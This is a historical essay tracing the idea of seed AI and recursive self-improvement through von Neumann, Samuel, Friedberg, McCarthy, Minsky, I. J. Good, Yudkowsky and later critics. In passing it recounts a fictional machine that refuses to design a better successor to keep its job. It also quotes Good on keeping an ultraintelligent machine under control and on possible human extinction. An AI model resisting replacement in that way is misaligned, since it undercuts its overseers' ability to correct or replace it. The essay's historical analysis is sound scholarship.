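# Where the idea of seed AI came from: Good, Eurisko, self-improving programs and Yudkowsky's additions

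## Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and the question of sources

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that understands its own program well enough to rewrite it, becomes more intelligent as a result, and uses that added intelligence to rewrite itself again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who later co-founded the Singularity Institute, set out the idea in 1998. John von Neumann and Marvin Minsky had already written about machines that might build better machines or improve themselves. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a sufficiently clever machine would design cleverer ones, and by the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko was altering some of its own rules. How much of this earlier work reached Yudkowsky, and how much of seed AI was new, depends partly on how seed AI is defined.

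The most compact definition of seed AI comes from a mailing-list argument. Rob Harris had dismissed talk of seed AI turning into a self-aware enemy of humanity, and had compared the idea to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky (1999) replied on 24 November 1999 in *Re: AI*, defining a seed AI as "an AI that understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture (the overall organisation of the program's parts). The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses its new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure". By that Yudkowsky meant nanotechnology, the building of things at molecular scale.

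Only the hardware limit would actually stop the AI from improving, and an AI that can build new technology can presumably build itself better hardware. Yudkowsky (1998) had already written in *Singularity Analysis* that an AI's computing power would rise sharply once it could improve circuit design or help with molecular-scale manufacturing.

The definition depends mainly on the word "understands". When Harris asked what it meant, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, only pointed to a section of a longer work. Yudkowsky (2002) gave a more usable answer in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which described degrees of understanding. An optimising compiler rewrites code to run faster while doing the same job, but Yudkowsky did not count it as understanding the code. An AI at the next level up would grasp what code is for. Programmers can build a stack (a store that returns the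 last item put in) as either a linked list or an array, and this AI would see what the two have in common.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky published on 1 January 2000, a seed AI is "initially dumber than human". But he did not mean something tiny and simple that grows by itself, as "seed" may suggest. The 2002 paper argues that self-improvement yields nothing until the AI already has some general intelligence. In *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) roughly estimated that perhaps 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it "Friendly", by which he meant having benevolent goals.

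That last 10% was not in the 1999 definition, which was also stricter. In 1999 a seed AI was an AI that could understand and rewrite itself; in the 2002 paper it was one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". A crude early system with the right design but hardly any ability fits the later wording much better, which matters when someone asks whether an old program was a seed AI.

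### Four things that look alike

People use the phrase "self-improving machine" for at least four different things, and whether an older proposal anticipated seed AI often depends on which of them it described.

The most familiar kind of self-improving software is a program that learns. A genetic algorithm, for example, repeatedly scores a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst and recombines the best. The solutions improve, but the procedure that produces them stays as the programmer wrote it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed such software in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) and used Yudkowsky's term for this pattern, "non-recursive optimisation", in which one component optimises another.

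Self-modification is any change a program makes to its own code or rules, for better or worse. It is quite common and, on its own, not very impressive. A program can change its code without learning anything. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their instructions to evade detection software, but the underlying algorithm stays the same.

Another case is a machine that designs a different and better machine, possibly without changing its own program. Good's ultraintelligent machine is the standard example, since it would surpass every human at intellectual activities, including designing machines.

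Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also raises the ability to make further improvements. For example, a program might find a better way of searching and use it to look for the next one. Eurisko, which had heuristics (rules of thumb) for modifying heuristics, was an early attempt at something like this. An optimising compiler run on its own source code doesn't qualify, because it becomes faster without getting better at devising optimisations. Yampolskiy's illustrative figures are a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, falling to zero after a few more. A system that buys more memory of the kind it already has doesn't qualify either; it would have to engineer a better kind. In 2015 Yampolskiy classed recursive self-improvement as a purely theoretical concept, with no working example.

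Yudkowsky drew the same boundary in his 2002 paper by separating the improver from what it improves. Human culture grows at an accelerating rate because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains that acquire it have stayed essentially the same. Evolution also kept working in the same way while the hominid line changed faster and faster. He called such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements feed back directly into the intelligence of the improver. On this account, Harris's comparison with the evolution of life fails because evolution lacks this direct feedback, which was supposed to set seed AI apart.

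A seed AI rewrites its own code, and its gains compound. Gains can also compound in a line of machines that each design a better successor, even if no machine ever edits itself. Yampolskiy gives a reason to think this difference is small. A program undergoing recursive self-improvement might replace most of its code from one generation to the next, and at that point it is hard to say what "self" refers to. He suggests that such a program is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, which is nearly what a machine does when it designs its successor.

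I think a practical difference remains, because a program that edits itself can start with far less ability than a machine that has to design a whole better machine. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to work on small parts of itself, using simple measures of performance that its programmers supplied, while the programmers did nearly all of the important work.

There are two objections to the general idea. The first is that an intelligence modifying itself is circular, and so impossible. Yudkowsky called this a non sequitur because it treats intelligence as a single opaque function. A mind consists of many subsystems, and the intelligence at the top can improve the processes underneath without having to deal with itself as a whole. The second objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the process needs more than human ability to start. Yampolskiy noted this argument and regarded it as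 an open problem whether any system can deliberately invent something more capable than itself.

### Yudkowsky and the main texts

Yudkowsky announced "Coding a Transhuman AI", the first of the seed AI texts, in September 1998, four days before his 19th birthday. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives his date of birth as 11 September 1979. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* reports that he never attended college. He published on his own web pages and on mailing lists. On 27 July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

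The main texts are these:

- "Staring into the Singularity" (1996). Yudkowsky announced it on 18 November in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. The Singularity, as he used the word, is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The essay argues that humans cannot comprehend beings smarter than themselves, and urges readers to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.
- "Coding a Transhuman AI" (1998; version 2 in 2000). The announcement of 7 September 1998, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, describes a work about half finished at 210 kilobytes, and offers "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of several alternative titles. Version 2.0a followed on 18 May 2000, and in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* Yudkowsky billed it as instructions for building "a self-improving or 'seed' AI".
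- "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001). It was online by 5 August, when Yudkowsky linked to it in *Milestones for GISAI*.
- "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (2002). Yudkowsky circulated a draft in April as a chapter for a forthcoming academic book. Its third part has the title "Seed AI".

Some of these dates are uncertain because Yudkowsky revised his web pages in place. One copy of *The Plan to Singularity*, for instance, has a last-modified date of 25 April 2001 and contains notes about the Institute that he cannot have written before the summer of 2000. A sentence in such a copy is good evidence of what he thought by 2001, but weaker evidence of what he thought when the page first appeared. Mailing-list posts are easier to date because the archive stamps each one with a date.

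### What counts as evidence of influence

An old passage's resemblance to seed AI is weak evidence that Yudkowsky got the idea there, because such passages are easy to find. The evidence for actual influence varies in strength.

The best evidence that a writer drew on a source is a citation. *Singularity Analysis* discusses Eurisko by name, so Yudkowsky knew of the program in 1998, and the 2002 paper cites Lenat's 1983 article on it. But a citation proves only that the writer knew the work by the time of citing it, which may be long after forming the idea. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* credits Good with the thesis of an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky wrote that paper much later, so it is almost no evidence that he knew Good's work in 1998.

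A writer's own account of what they read is nearly as good, and sometimes reveals more than a bibliography does. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalled borrowing a book by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge from a library, and gave the page and paragraph where he met the idea of the Singularity and decided what to do with his life. But people misremember or tidy up how they came to believe things. A writer can also credit someone for raising an objection. Yudkowsky credited the philosopher Max More with prompting "Coding a Transhuman AI", but More had done so by doubting that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything greater, so he shouldn't be listed as a source of the answer.

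The evidence of influence is weaker for ideas that were available to Yudkowsky but have no known link to him. Minsky wrote in 1966 that once programs had a real capacity for self-improvement, a rapid evolutionary process would begin. The passage had been in print for three decades by 1998. The 2002 bibliography lists a 1994 article by Minsky, but not the 1966 one. Unless something else ties the 1966 passage to Yudkowsky, we can say only that he could have read it or picked up the idea from someone who had.

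To claim an independent parallel, we need some positive reason to believe that two people reached an idea separately. Yudkowsky describes such a case in the acknowledgements of the 2002 paper. While editing a draft, he came across an article by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou that already contained one of the paper's main theoretical foundations, the idea that concepts are built out of perceptual experience. He gave Barsalou full credit for publishing it first. We have only Yudkowsky's word for the order of events, though people don't usually invent stories that give someone else priority.

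The 2002 paper's bibliography has about a hundred entries, none of them by Good. Since the paper discusses the process Good had described, this is some evidence that Yudkowsky was not working from Good's writing, but it is far from conclusive. In the acknowledgements, Yudkowsky apologises to all the authors whose ideas he had unknowingly duplicated. Good's absence from the 1998 web pages is even weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky was then a self-taught teenager and nobody required him to give references.

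In November 1999, in an exchange with Harris, Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the term "seed AI". The record is consistent with this, since the announcement of September 1998 already uses the term. Harris had met it on a philosophy list some eight months before the exchange and had taken it as a showy name for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers. Yudkowsky replied that he had published the term before then, but allowed that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with a completely different meaning. Coining the term is separate from originating the idea, which Minsky expressed without it when he wrote of a machine improving "both itself and its model of itself".

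## Proposals for self-improving machines, 1948 to 1966

The idea of a machine that produces a better machine is almost as old as the electronic computer. Von Neumann was lecturing on it by 1948, eighteen years before Minsky's prediction. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel and Richard Friedberg, both using an IBM 704, ran programs that changed part of what controlled their own behaviour. Neither program came close to what von Neumann and Minsky had in mind, partly for reasons that people at the time understood quite well.

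### A threshold of complexity

Von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design some of the first computers, started from the observation that a machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it makes, since it has to contain both the instructions for making them and the means of following those instructions. If this were true of all machines, a machine could only build simpler ones. But living things reproduce without getting simpler, and some of their descendants have become far more complex through evolution.

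In a series of lectures that began in 1948 with *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann argued that there is a critical level of complexity for automata. An automaton is a self-acting machine, and he counted organisms as natural automata. Below the critical level, automata can build only automata simpler than themselves, a process he called "degenerative". Above it, if things are properly arranged, each automaton can build others that are more complex and have greater potential than it has. He called this process "explosive" in a passage from his 1949 lectures that Yampolskiy quotes. The word fits because each more capable automaton can build one that is more capable still, but it was not a forecast of how fast this would happen.

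He proved only that a machine can build another machine as complex as itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes the design as having a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit. The building unit builds the machine described on a tape, the copying unit copies the tape, and the control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the whole three-part machine, the result is a second machine with its own tape.

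Von Neumann's machine uses its tape in two ways, as instructions to follow and as a pattern to copy without interpreting it. This avoids an infinite regress, in which a machine containing a full description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on.

Machines don't have to degenerate, because the building unit can build anything that a tape describes, including a machine more complex than itself, provided someone supplies the tape. Von Neumann noted that random errors in copying the tape would pass to the offspring, much as mutations do, so such machines might evolve better designs. But the machine never examines its description or looks for ways to improve it. Von Neumann also had no precise measure of complexity, so the threshold remained an informal idea, and he did not show that successive machines above it would keep getting more complex.

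Yampolskiy says that von Neumann, Minsky and Good all published on the idea in 1966. That date is misleading for von Neumann, who died in 1957. Arthur Burks edited and completed his book after his death (von Neumann and Burks, 1966), and the lectures in it were about seventeen years old when it was published.

Self-improvement was also on the agenda when artificial intelligence began as a field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten people in the summer of 1956. The opening paragraph lists machines that "improve themselves" among the aims, and "Self-Improvement" is the fifth of seven topics. McCarthy and his colleagues give it three sentences, writing that a truly intelligent machine will probably do things best described as self-improvement, that some schemes for this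 already exist and deserve further study, and that the question can probably be studied abstractly as well.

The proposal doesn't name the schemes or specify what part of the machine would change or how the machine would determine whether a change had helped. It treats self-improvement as something an already intelligent machine does, and doesn't suggest that the improvements would make the machine better at improving itself. The participants didn't fill these gaps that summer. They came at different times, worked on their own projects and reached no agreement on a general theory of learning.

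### Two programs that changed themselves

Samuel had a learning program for checkers (draughts) running by 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes it in full. To choose a move, the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. It then worked backwards, assuming it would always pick the move with the best score and its opponent the move with the worst. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each measuring a feature of the board, such as how freely one side could move compared with the other.

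In the more ambitious of Samuel's two learning methods, the program adjusted this formula as it played. (In the other it simply stored positions and their scores, about 53,000 of them, and became a rather better than average novice.) The adjustment worked like this:

1. The program scored the current position with its formula and saved the result.
2. After the next exchange of moves, it compared the saved score with the score it now got by looking ahead. The look-ahead score was more trustworthy, because the further ahead a program looks, the less it depends on the formula being good.
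3. If the look-ahead score was higher, the terms that had counted in the position's favour probably deserved more weight. If it was lower, they deserved less. The program kept a running record of how well each term agreed with these errors and set the weights from that.
4. The formula used 16 terms at a time out of a list of 38. After each move the term with the weakest record got a mark against it. After eight marks the program sent that term to the back of the reserve list and brought in the one at the front.

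The program practiced by playing against itself. One player, Alpha, changed its formula during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its formula fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set the most heavily weighted term in Alpha's formula to zero, a drastic change meant to move Alpha away from a formula that was presumably not working.

In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play improved, and by the end people were calling the program a better-than-average player, but the learning was erratic. Alpha won six of its second seven games and only two of its last seven. Samuel then made several changes, including having the program replace terms a quarter as often and making Beta copy Alpha only if Alpha had a majority of wins. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned that the two results were not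 strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha for some of the second series. He concluded that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to beat the person who programmed it.

This design contains a small loop that resembles recursive self-improvement. The program computed look-ahead scores with its formula and then used them to correct the formula, so a better formula gave better corrections. The loop was limited because Samuel had written all 38 terms himself, and he reported that nobody had found a satisfactory way for the program to generate its own. He also expected Alpha to win less often as learning went on, since a good formula is harder to improve than a bad one.

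The rules for adjusting weights and swapping terms stayed fixed too. Samuel himself improved the learning procedure between the two series of games. The program couldn't change its goal either. Samuel fixed the term for being ahead in pieces, and if he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away. His follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported much stronger play from new methods, though not strong enough to outplay checker masters.

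Friedberg's experiment gave the machine more freedom but produced weaker results. He was a second-year medical student at Harvard who had spent the summer of 1957 at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported that he used the IBM 704 to simulate a simple computer called Herman, connected to a "teacher" and a "learner". Herman ran a program, the teacher set the problem and checked the result, and the learner altered the program.

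The learner worked directly on Herman's machine instructions. Friedberg described it in January 1958 as a procedure that tries many programs and, for each location in the program, picks the instruction most often associated with success. In principle the learner could find solutions that Friedberg never thought of, because nobody had given it a list of useful features like Samuel's. But it could revise only Herman's program, and neither the learner nor the teacher ever changed.

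Herman solved the problems Friedberg set, but Friedberg called the success limited and told the Crimson that he wasn't satisfied with how it had come about. He thought he was about as close to his ultimate goals as the first man to notice paper sticking to a comb had been to discovering radio. The following year, in *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the results. They compared runs with and without the scoring of individual instructions and found that scoring could help. Dividing a problem into parts and tackling them in order of difficulty also helped.

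Rewriting machine code worked so badly partly because a single instruction is rarely good or bad in itself. An instruction to copy a number is useful only if other instructions supply the right number and use the copy. So an instruction can get credit for a success that had little to do with it, or blame for a failure that the rest of the program caused.

In *Programs with Common Sense* (November 1958), the computer scientist John McCarthy cited Friedberg's work among others and pointed out two more difficulties with this approach. The first was that hardly any possible programs do anything interesting. The second, more important, was that a small and sensible change in behaviour usually doesn't correspond to a small change in the code. McCarthy compared this to an animal whose genes were a set of blueprints. A random change to a blueprint would usually produce a wart, parts that didn't fit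 together, or a drawing that nobody could build from.

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky described much the same obstacle, which he called the "Mesa Phenomenon". In hard problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one. A search that works by small steps therefore spends most of its time trying changes that have no effect, and so give no sign of which direction leads to improvement. Any later program that altered its own code, including Eurisko, faced the same difficulty.

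### Improving the improver

McCarthy also complained that Samuel's program could learn only simple changes of a kind the programmer had anticipated. He wrote that no existing or proposed scheme could discover anything as abstract as the principle of the opposition, which good checkers players use to judge who will be forced to give way.

McCarthy then listed five features a system would need to evolve human-level intelligence. The third was that all of its behaviour except the most routine must be improvable, and in particular that "the improving mechanism should be improvable". Neither Samuel's program nor Friedberg's met this condition. It is the central idea of recursive self-improvement, and McCarthy stated it eight years before Minsky's article. However, he presented it only as a design requirement and did not predict that a system meeting it would quickly surpass its makers.

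McCarthy was also working mainly on a different requirement, the second on his list, that interesting changes in behaviour must be simple to express. This was the focus of the "advice taker", a program he was planning with Minsky. Earlier programs had their heuristics built into the code. McCarthy wanted to write the advice taker's heuristics as sentences in a formal language, so that the program could reason with them and people could improve it just by telling it things. Being able to reason about its own methods brings a program closer to understanding itself. But the improvements would at first come from human advisers, and McCarthy had not yet started programming the system.

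Alan Turing had proposed a similar division of labour in 1950, in a passage that Yampolskiy treats as the start of this line of thought. Turing suggested writing a simple program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, with its teachers doing much of the work of improving it.

Minsky went furthest, predicting a "rapid evolutionary process" in "Artificial Intelligence", an article in *Information*, Scientific American's special issue of September 1966. Yampolskiy quotes him accurately but starts with the prediction, omitting the conditions that Minsky gives just before it, on page 260.

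Minsky said that no program could yet make a major change to its own basic structure. He blamed several early failures on relying too much on random trial and error. He was more impressed by an attempt at Carnegie to make the General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, improve the way it described problems. The Carnegie group had left that work unfinished, but Minsky thought newer programming tools would probably make it possible to complete.

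He went on to say that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. He saw no reason why a machine couldn't have both. A machine with a model of its own workings could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. Existing programs were "not quite smart enough" for this, since they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.

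Minsky then predicted that a machine would improve both itself and its model of itself. He used the word "threshold" for the point where this begins, as von Neumann's readers might have done. He would not guess how close it was, but he thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop.

Scientific American's own reprint of the passage, *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, appeared fifty years later. It keeps Minsky's conditions about what the program has to understand, which Yampolskiy omits, but cuts the sentence Yampolskiy includes about feedback, in which the machine improves its model of itself.

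Most of the general idea of recursive self-improvement was in print by 1966. Minsky had described a program that understands how it works, uses that understanding to improve itself, understands itself better as a result, and ends up more intelligent than people. Neither he nor von Neumann, McCarthy, Samuel or Friedberg described a program that reads and understands its own source code. Von Neumann's machine carries a complete description of itself but only follows and copies it. Friedberg's learner rewrote instructions without understanding what they were for.

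Minsky's case is harder to judge. His program needs a model of its own workings, which could mean its code or a much looser account of its methods. His remark that existing programs could improve only simpler programs suggests that he was thinking of programs that work on other programs. That is close to the idea of a program working on its own source code, though he doesn't propose this in the article.

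More importantly, there was no argument that the process would keep going. Minsky gave no reason why it should be rapid, and did not discuss what such a program would work on first or how much each improvement would help with the next. Samuel had expected his program's progress to slow as its formula improved. A program that could also revise its own learning procedure might avoid that limit or only reach a higher one, but none of these authors tried to work out which.

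## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1965

Good had already published the reason missing from Minsky's 1966 article. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he pointed out that people use their intelligence to design machines, so a machine far more intelligent than people should be better at designing machines, including intelligent ones. This argument takes up a few sentences of a paper more than fifty pages long. Most of the rest is a theory of how the brain handles memory and meaning.

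### From the lecture to the paper

Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) is mostly about perceptrons, the networks of simple artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was then developing. Good gave it as a lecture at IBM in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, while working for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service, and IBM issued the text the following June.

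On the last page, Good said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, he wrote. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

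Good expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having many exceedingly good ones. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because they would slow the transition and give people time to adapt.

The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) credits Good's 1959 text with the idea of an intelligence explosion. It also quotes von Neumann using the words "critical size" and "explosive" ten years earlier, in lectures that were still unpublished when Good spoke. The shared vocabulary is weak evidence that Good borrowed from von Neumann, since both terms would occur to anyone thinking of atomic energy. Good may also have had the idea long before 1959. When he mentioned the explosion in 1965, he cited three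 earlier pieces of his own, the oldest of which was a book review from 1951.

Good developed the paper from talks at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He finished a first draft that April and amended it slightly in May 1964. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. A speaker at one of the meetings made a similar point. Good replied that they had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

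### The argument

The 1959 lecture mentioned only a machine that was "good enough". The 1965 paper has a definition. Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and then argued as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

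Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher David Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes the passage.

Good didn't say what the new machines would be better than. If he meant better than anything people could design, his claim follows, or nearly follows, from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. But an explosion requires a machine that can design something better than itself. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing reasoning. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If it is better at design than they are, it can design a machine more intelligent than any they could design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The new machine can do the same, and so can each one after it.

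Good's definition answers the common objection that being intelligent doesn't make someone a good designer. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, would not deny that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Good's first machine can't have this weakness, because it surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, including design. But its successor could, and if it were better at chemistry and chess but no better at design, the series would stop there.

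### One designer against a profession

Good's definition compares the machine with individual people, but no one person designs a computer. A machine could far surpass the best engineer alive and still get less done than the thousands of engineers who built it. In that case Chalmers's reasoning fails, because the machine may be unable to improve on what they did together.

The history of computer chips suggests how much labour is involved. Thorstad cites an economic study which found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years, but only because the industry devoted far more people and money to the work.

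Two natural replies are that the machine could be very fast and that people could build many of them. Good expected the pulses in a computer to become about a million times as fast as those in a brain. If an ultraintelligent machine worked even a thousand times as fast as an engineer, it could do the work of a thousand engineers. In his 1959 lecture, Good also envisaged a great many such machines. He didn't use either point to support the step to better machines, though, and neither removes every obstacle. New hardware still requires mines, factories and power stations, which Thorstad lists among the likely bottlenecks because nobody could expect to speed them all up a thousandfold overnight.

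I think this objection gives more reason to expect a later explosion than to rule one out. The process could start once the machines together outdid the whole profession of machine designers, which is a much harder condition to meet than the one in Good's definition.

### Does each gain pay for the next?

Even an endless series of better machines need not produce an explosion. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to an increase of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, as Good said, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

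We can write this as a formula. Let g be the first proportional gain, and let each later gain be r times the one before it. After n generations, starting from intelligence I₀, the result is

Iₙ = I₀ × (1 + g) × (1 + rg) × (1 + r²g) × … × (1 + rⁿ⁻¹g)

If r is 1, every generation gains the same percentage. With gains of 10%, the machines pass 100 times their starting level in the 49th generation. If r is less than 1, the machines' level has a ceiling that depends heavily on r. With a first gain of 10%, the ceiling is about 1.2 times the starting level when r is 0.5, about seven times when r is 0.95, and about 17,000 times when r is 0.99.

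Good's conclusion can hold even if the gains shrink, but only if they shrink very slowly, and he gave no reason to think they would. Yudkowsky tried to model this in 1998 and later opened a long paper with Good's paragraph, which he treated as a question about growth rates.

Chalmers uses the name "proportionality thesis" for the assumption that the gains hold up, meaning that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he compares Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small difference in their ability to design things led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It is also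 far from clear that Turing's design ability was only slightly above average.

Thorstad himself thinks research gets harder over time because the easy discoveries are made first, as in fishing a pond that is never restocked. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He argues that this decline comes from the difficulty of the remaining problems, so replacing human researchers with machines would not prevent it.

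Progress in chips continued for more than forty years despite the eighteenfold fall in research productivity, because the resources going into research grew fast enough to make up for it. In an intelligence explosion, those resources would include the machines, which would be improving too. The outcome would depend on whether the designers improved faster than the problems got harder. Falling productivity alone doesn't settle that, but it does mean that Good wasn't justified in writing "unquestionably".

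All these percentages require a scale for measuring intelligence, which Good didn't provide. His definition only ranks the machine above people. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore limits it to scales that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well.

### The subassembly theory

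Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, or of thought, or both. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a single element of consciousness corresponds to a cell assembly. A cell assembly is a large group of neurons that excite one another and stay active together for up to about half a second. In the version Good adopted, an active assembly also inhibits the rest of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, so only one assembly can dominate at a time. A word or a familiar phrase often has its own assembly.

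A sentence that takes ten seconds to say would involve about twenty assemblies, one after another. To follow it, the brain has to keep some trace of the earlier assemblies. Good proposed that subassemblies, which are smaller and more densely connected groups of neurons, keep this trace. When an assembly becomes fatigued and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, without taking over the cortex. They help determine which assembly becomes active next. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies.

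Good illustrated this with A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. Suppose Aitken's brain has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The assembly for 6 can't determine the next digit by itself, because different digits follow 6 at different places in pi. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the part he has memorised, the last six digits always determine the next one. For example, 415926 is always followed by 5. Each digit's subassemblies die out at different times, so those still active show which digits he has just recited and how long ago. Good added that finding out how slowly Aitken could recite without losing his place would help to show how many subassemblies there are and how long they last.

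In this theory, long-term memory depends on the strengths of synapses, the junctions between neurons. A synapse that helps make a neuron fire has a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and an unused one has a small chance of becoming one step weaker.

Good then used the theory to explain meaning. Roughly, what a statement means to somebody is the difference it makes to what they are likely to think next. For each assembly A that might come next, he compared two probabilities:

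log [ P(A, having heard the statement) / P(A, having heard that it is false) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the person's preceding thoughts and frame of mind, and the person has to believe what they hear. Good suggested that the values for every A in every such context were a reasonable first approximation to the statement's meaning. In the brain, the meaning would consist of the subassemblies that the statement leaves active.

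Good thought that brains store meanings because this takes fewer resources than storing words. If people can express every idea in a hundred ways, a brain that stored each wording separately would have to record 10,000 links between wordings for every link between two ideas. An ultraintelligent machine would need just as many links to store wordings, so it too would need to work with meanings.

Good acknowledged that his theory was speculative. He said his estimate that a word's assembly takes up about a thirtieth of the cortex was not much better than a guess. His argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the theory, which concerns only the first ultraintelligent machine. Such machines would design all the later ones, and Good declined to guess what principles they would use.

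### Building the machine and paying for it

Good thought the brain's great advantage was that it does so much at once. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, far too many for a machine that processes them one by one to have the strength of every association immediately available. Good therefore expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time, probably as an artificial neural network.

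Wiring so many artificial neurons together would be expensive, so Good suggested giving them tiny short-range radios. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and learning would consist of tuning them more accurately. The network would use an ordinary computer for the parts of thinking that people already knew how to formalise. It would also have senses and perhaps artificial limbs, because a human would have to teach it much as one teaches a child, with rewards and punishments.

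Good based his estimate of the machine's value on a published claim that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", although "the sign is uncertain". Good opens the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, but he also thought it might make the human race redundant. Simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, would cost about $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of Keynes's estimated worth, or £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

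The claim that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as human-level intelligence has little support. If it means that twice as many neurons would be enough, Good's own paper includes a possible counterexample. He cites an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human being, and adds, apparently as a joke, that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. Elsewhere he says that a well-designed machine with a billion components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with ten thousand billion. By those figures, good design matters far more than a doubled budget. That would have been a better reason to expect a lot from a machine that could design machines, but Good didn't make this connection.

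In the 1958 lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. This assumed that people would succeed within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he still expected one within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

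### Compared with a seed AI

Good's intelligence explosion happens through a series of new machines, but the 1965 paper has one passage about a machine that improves itself. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". This machine improves by adding parts, and Good didn't mention any change to its program.

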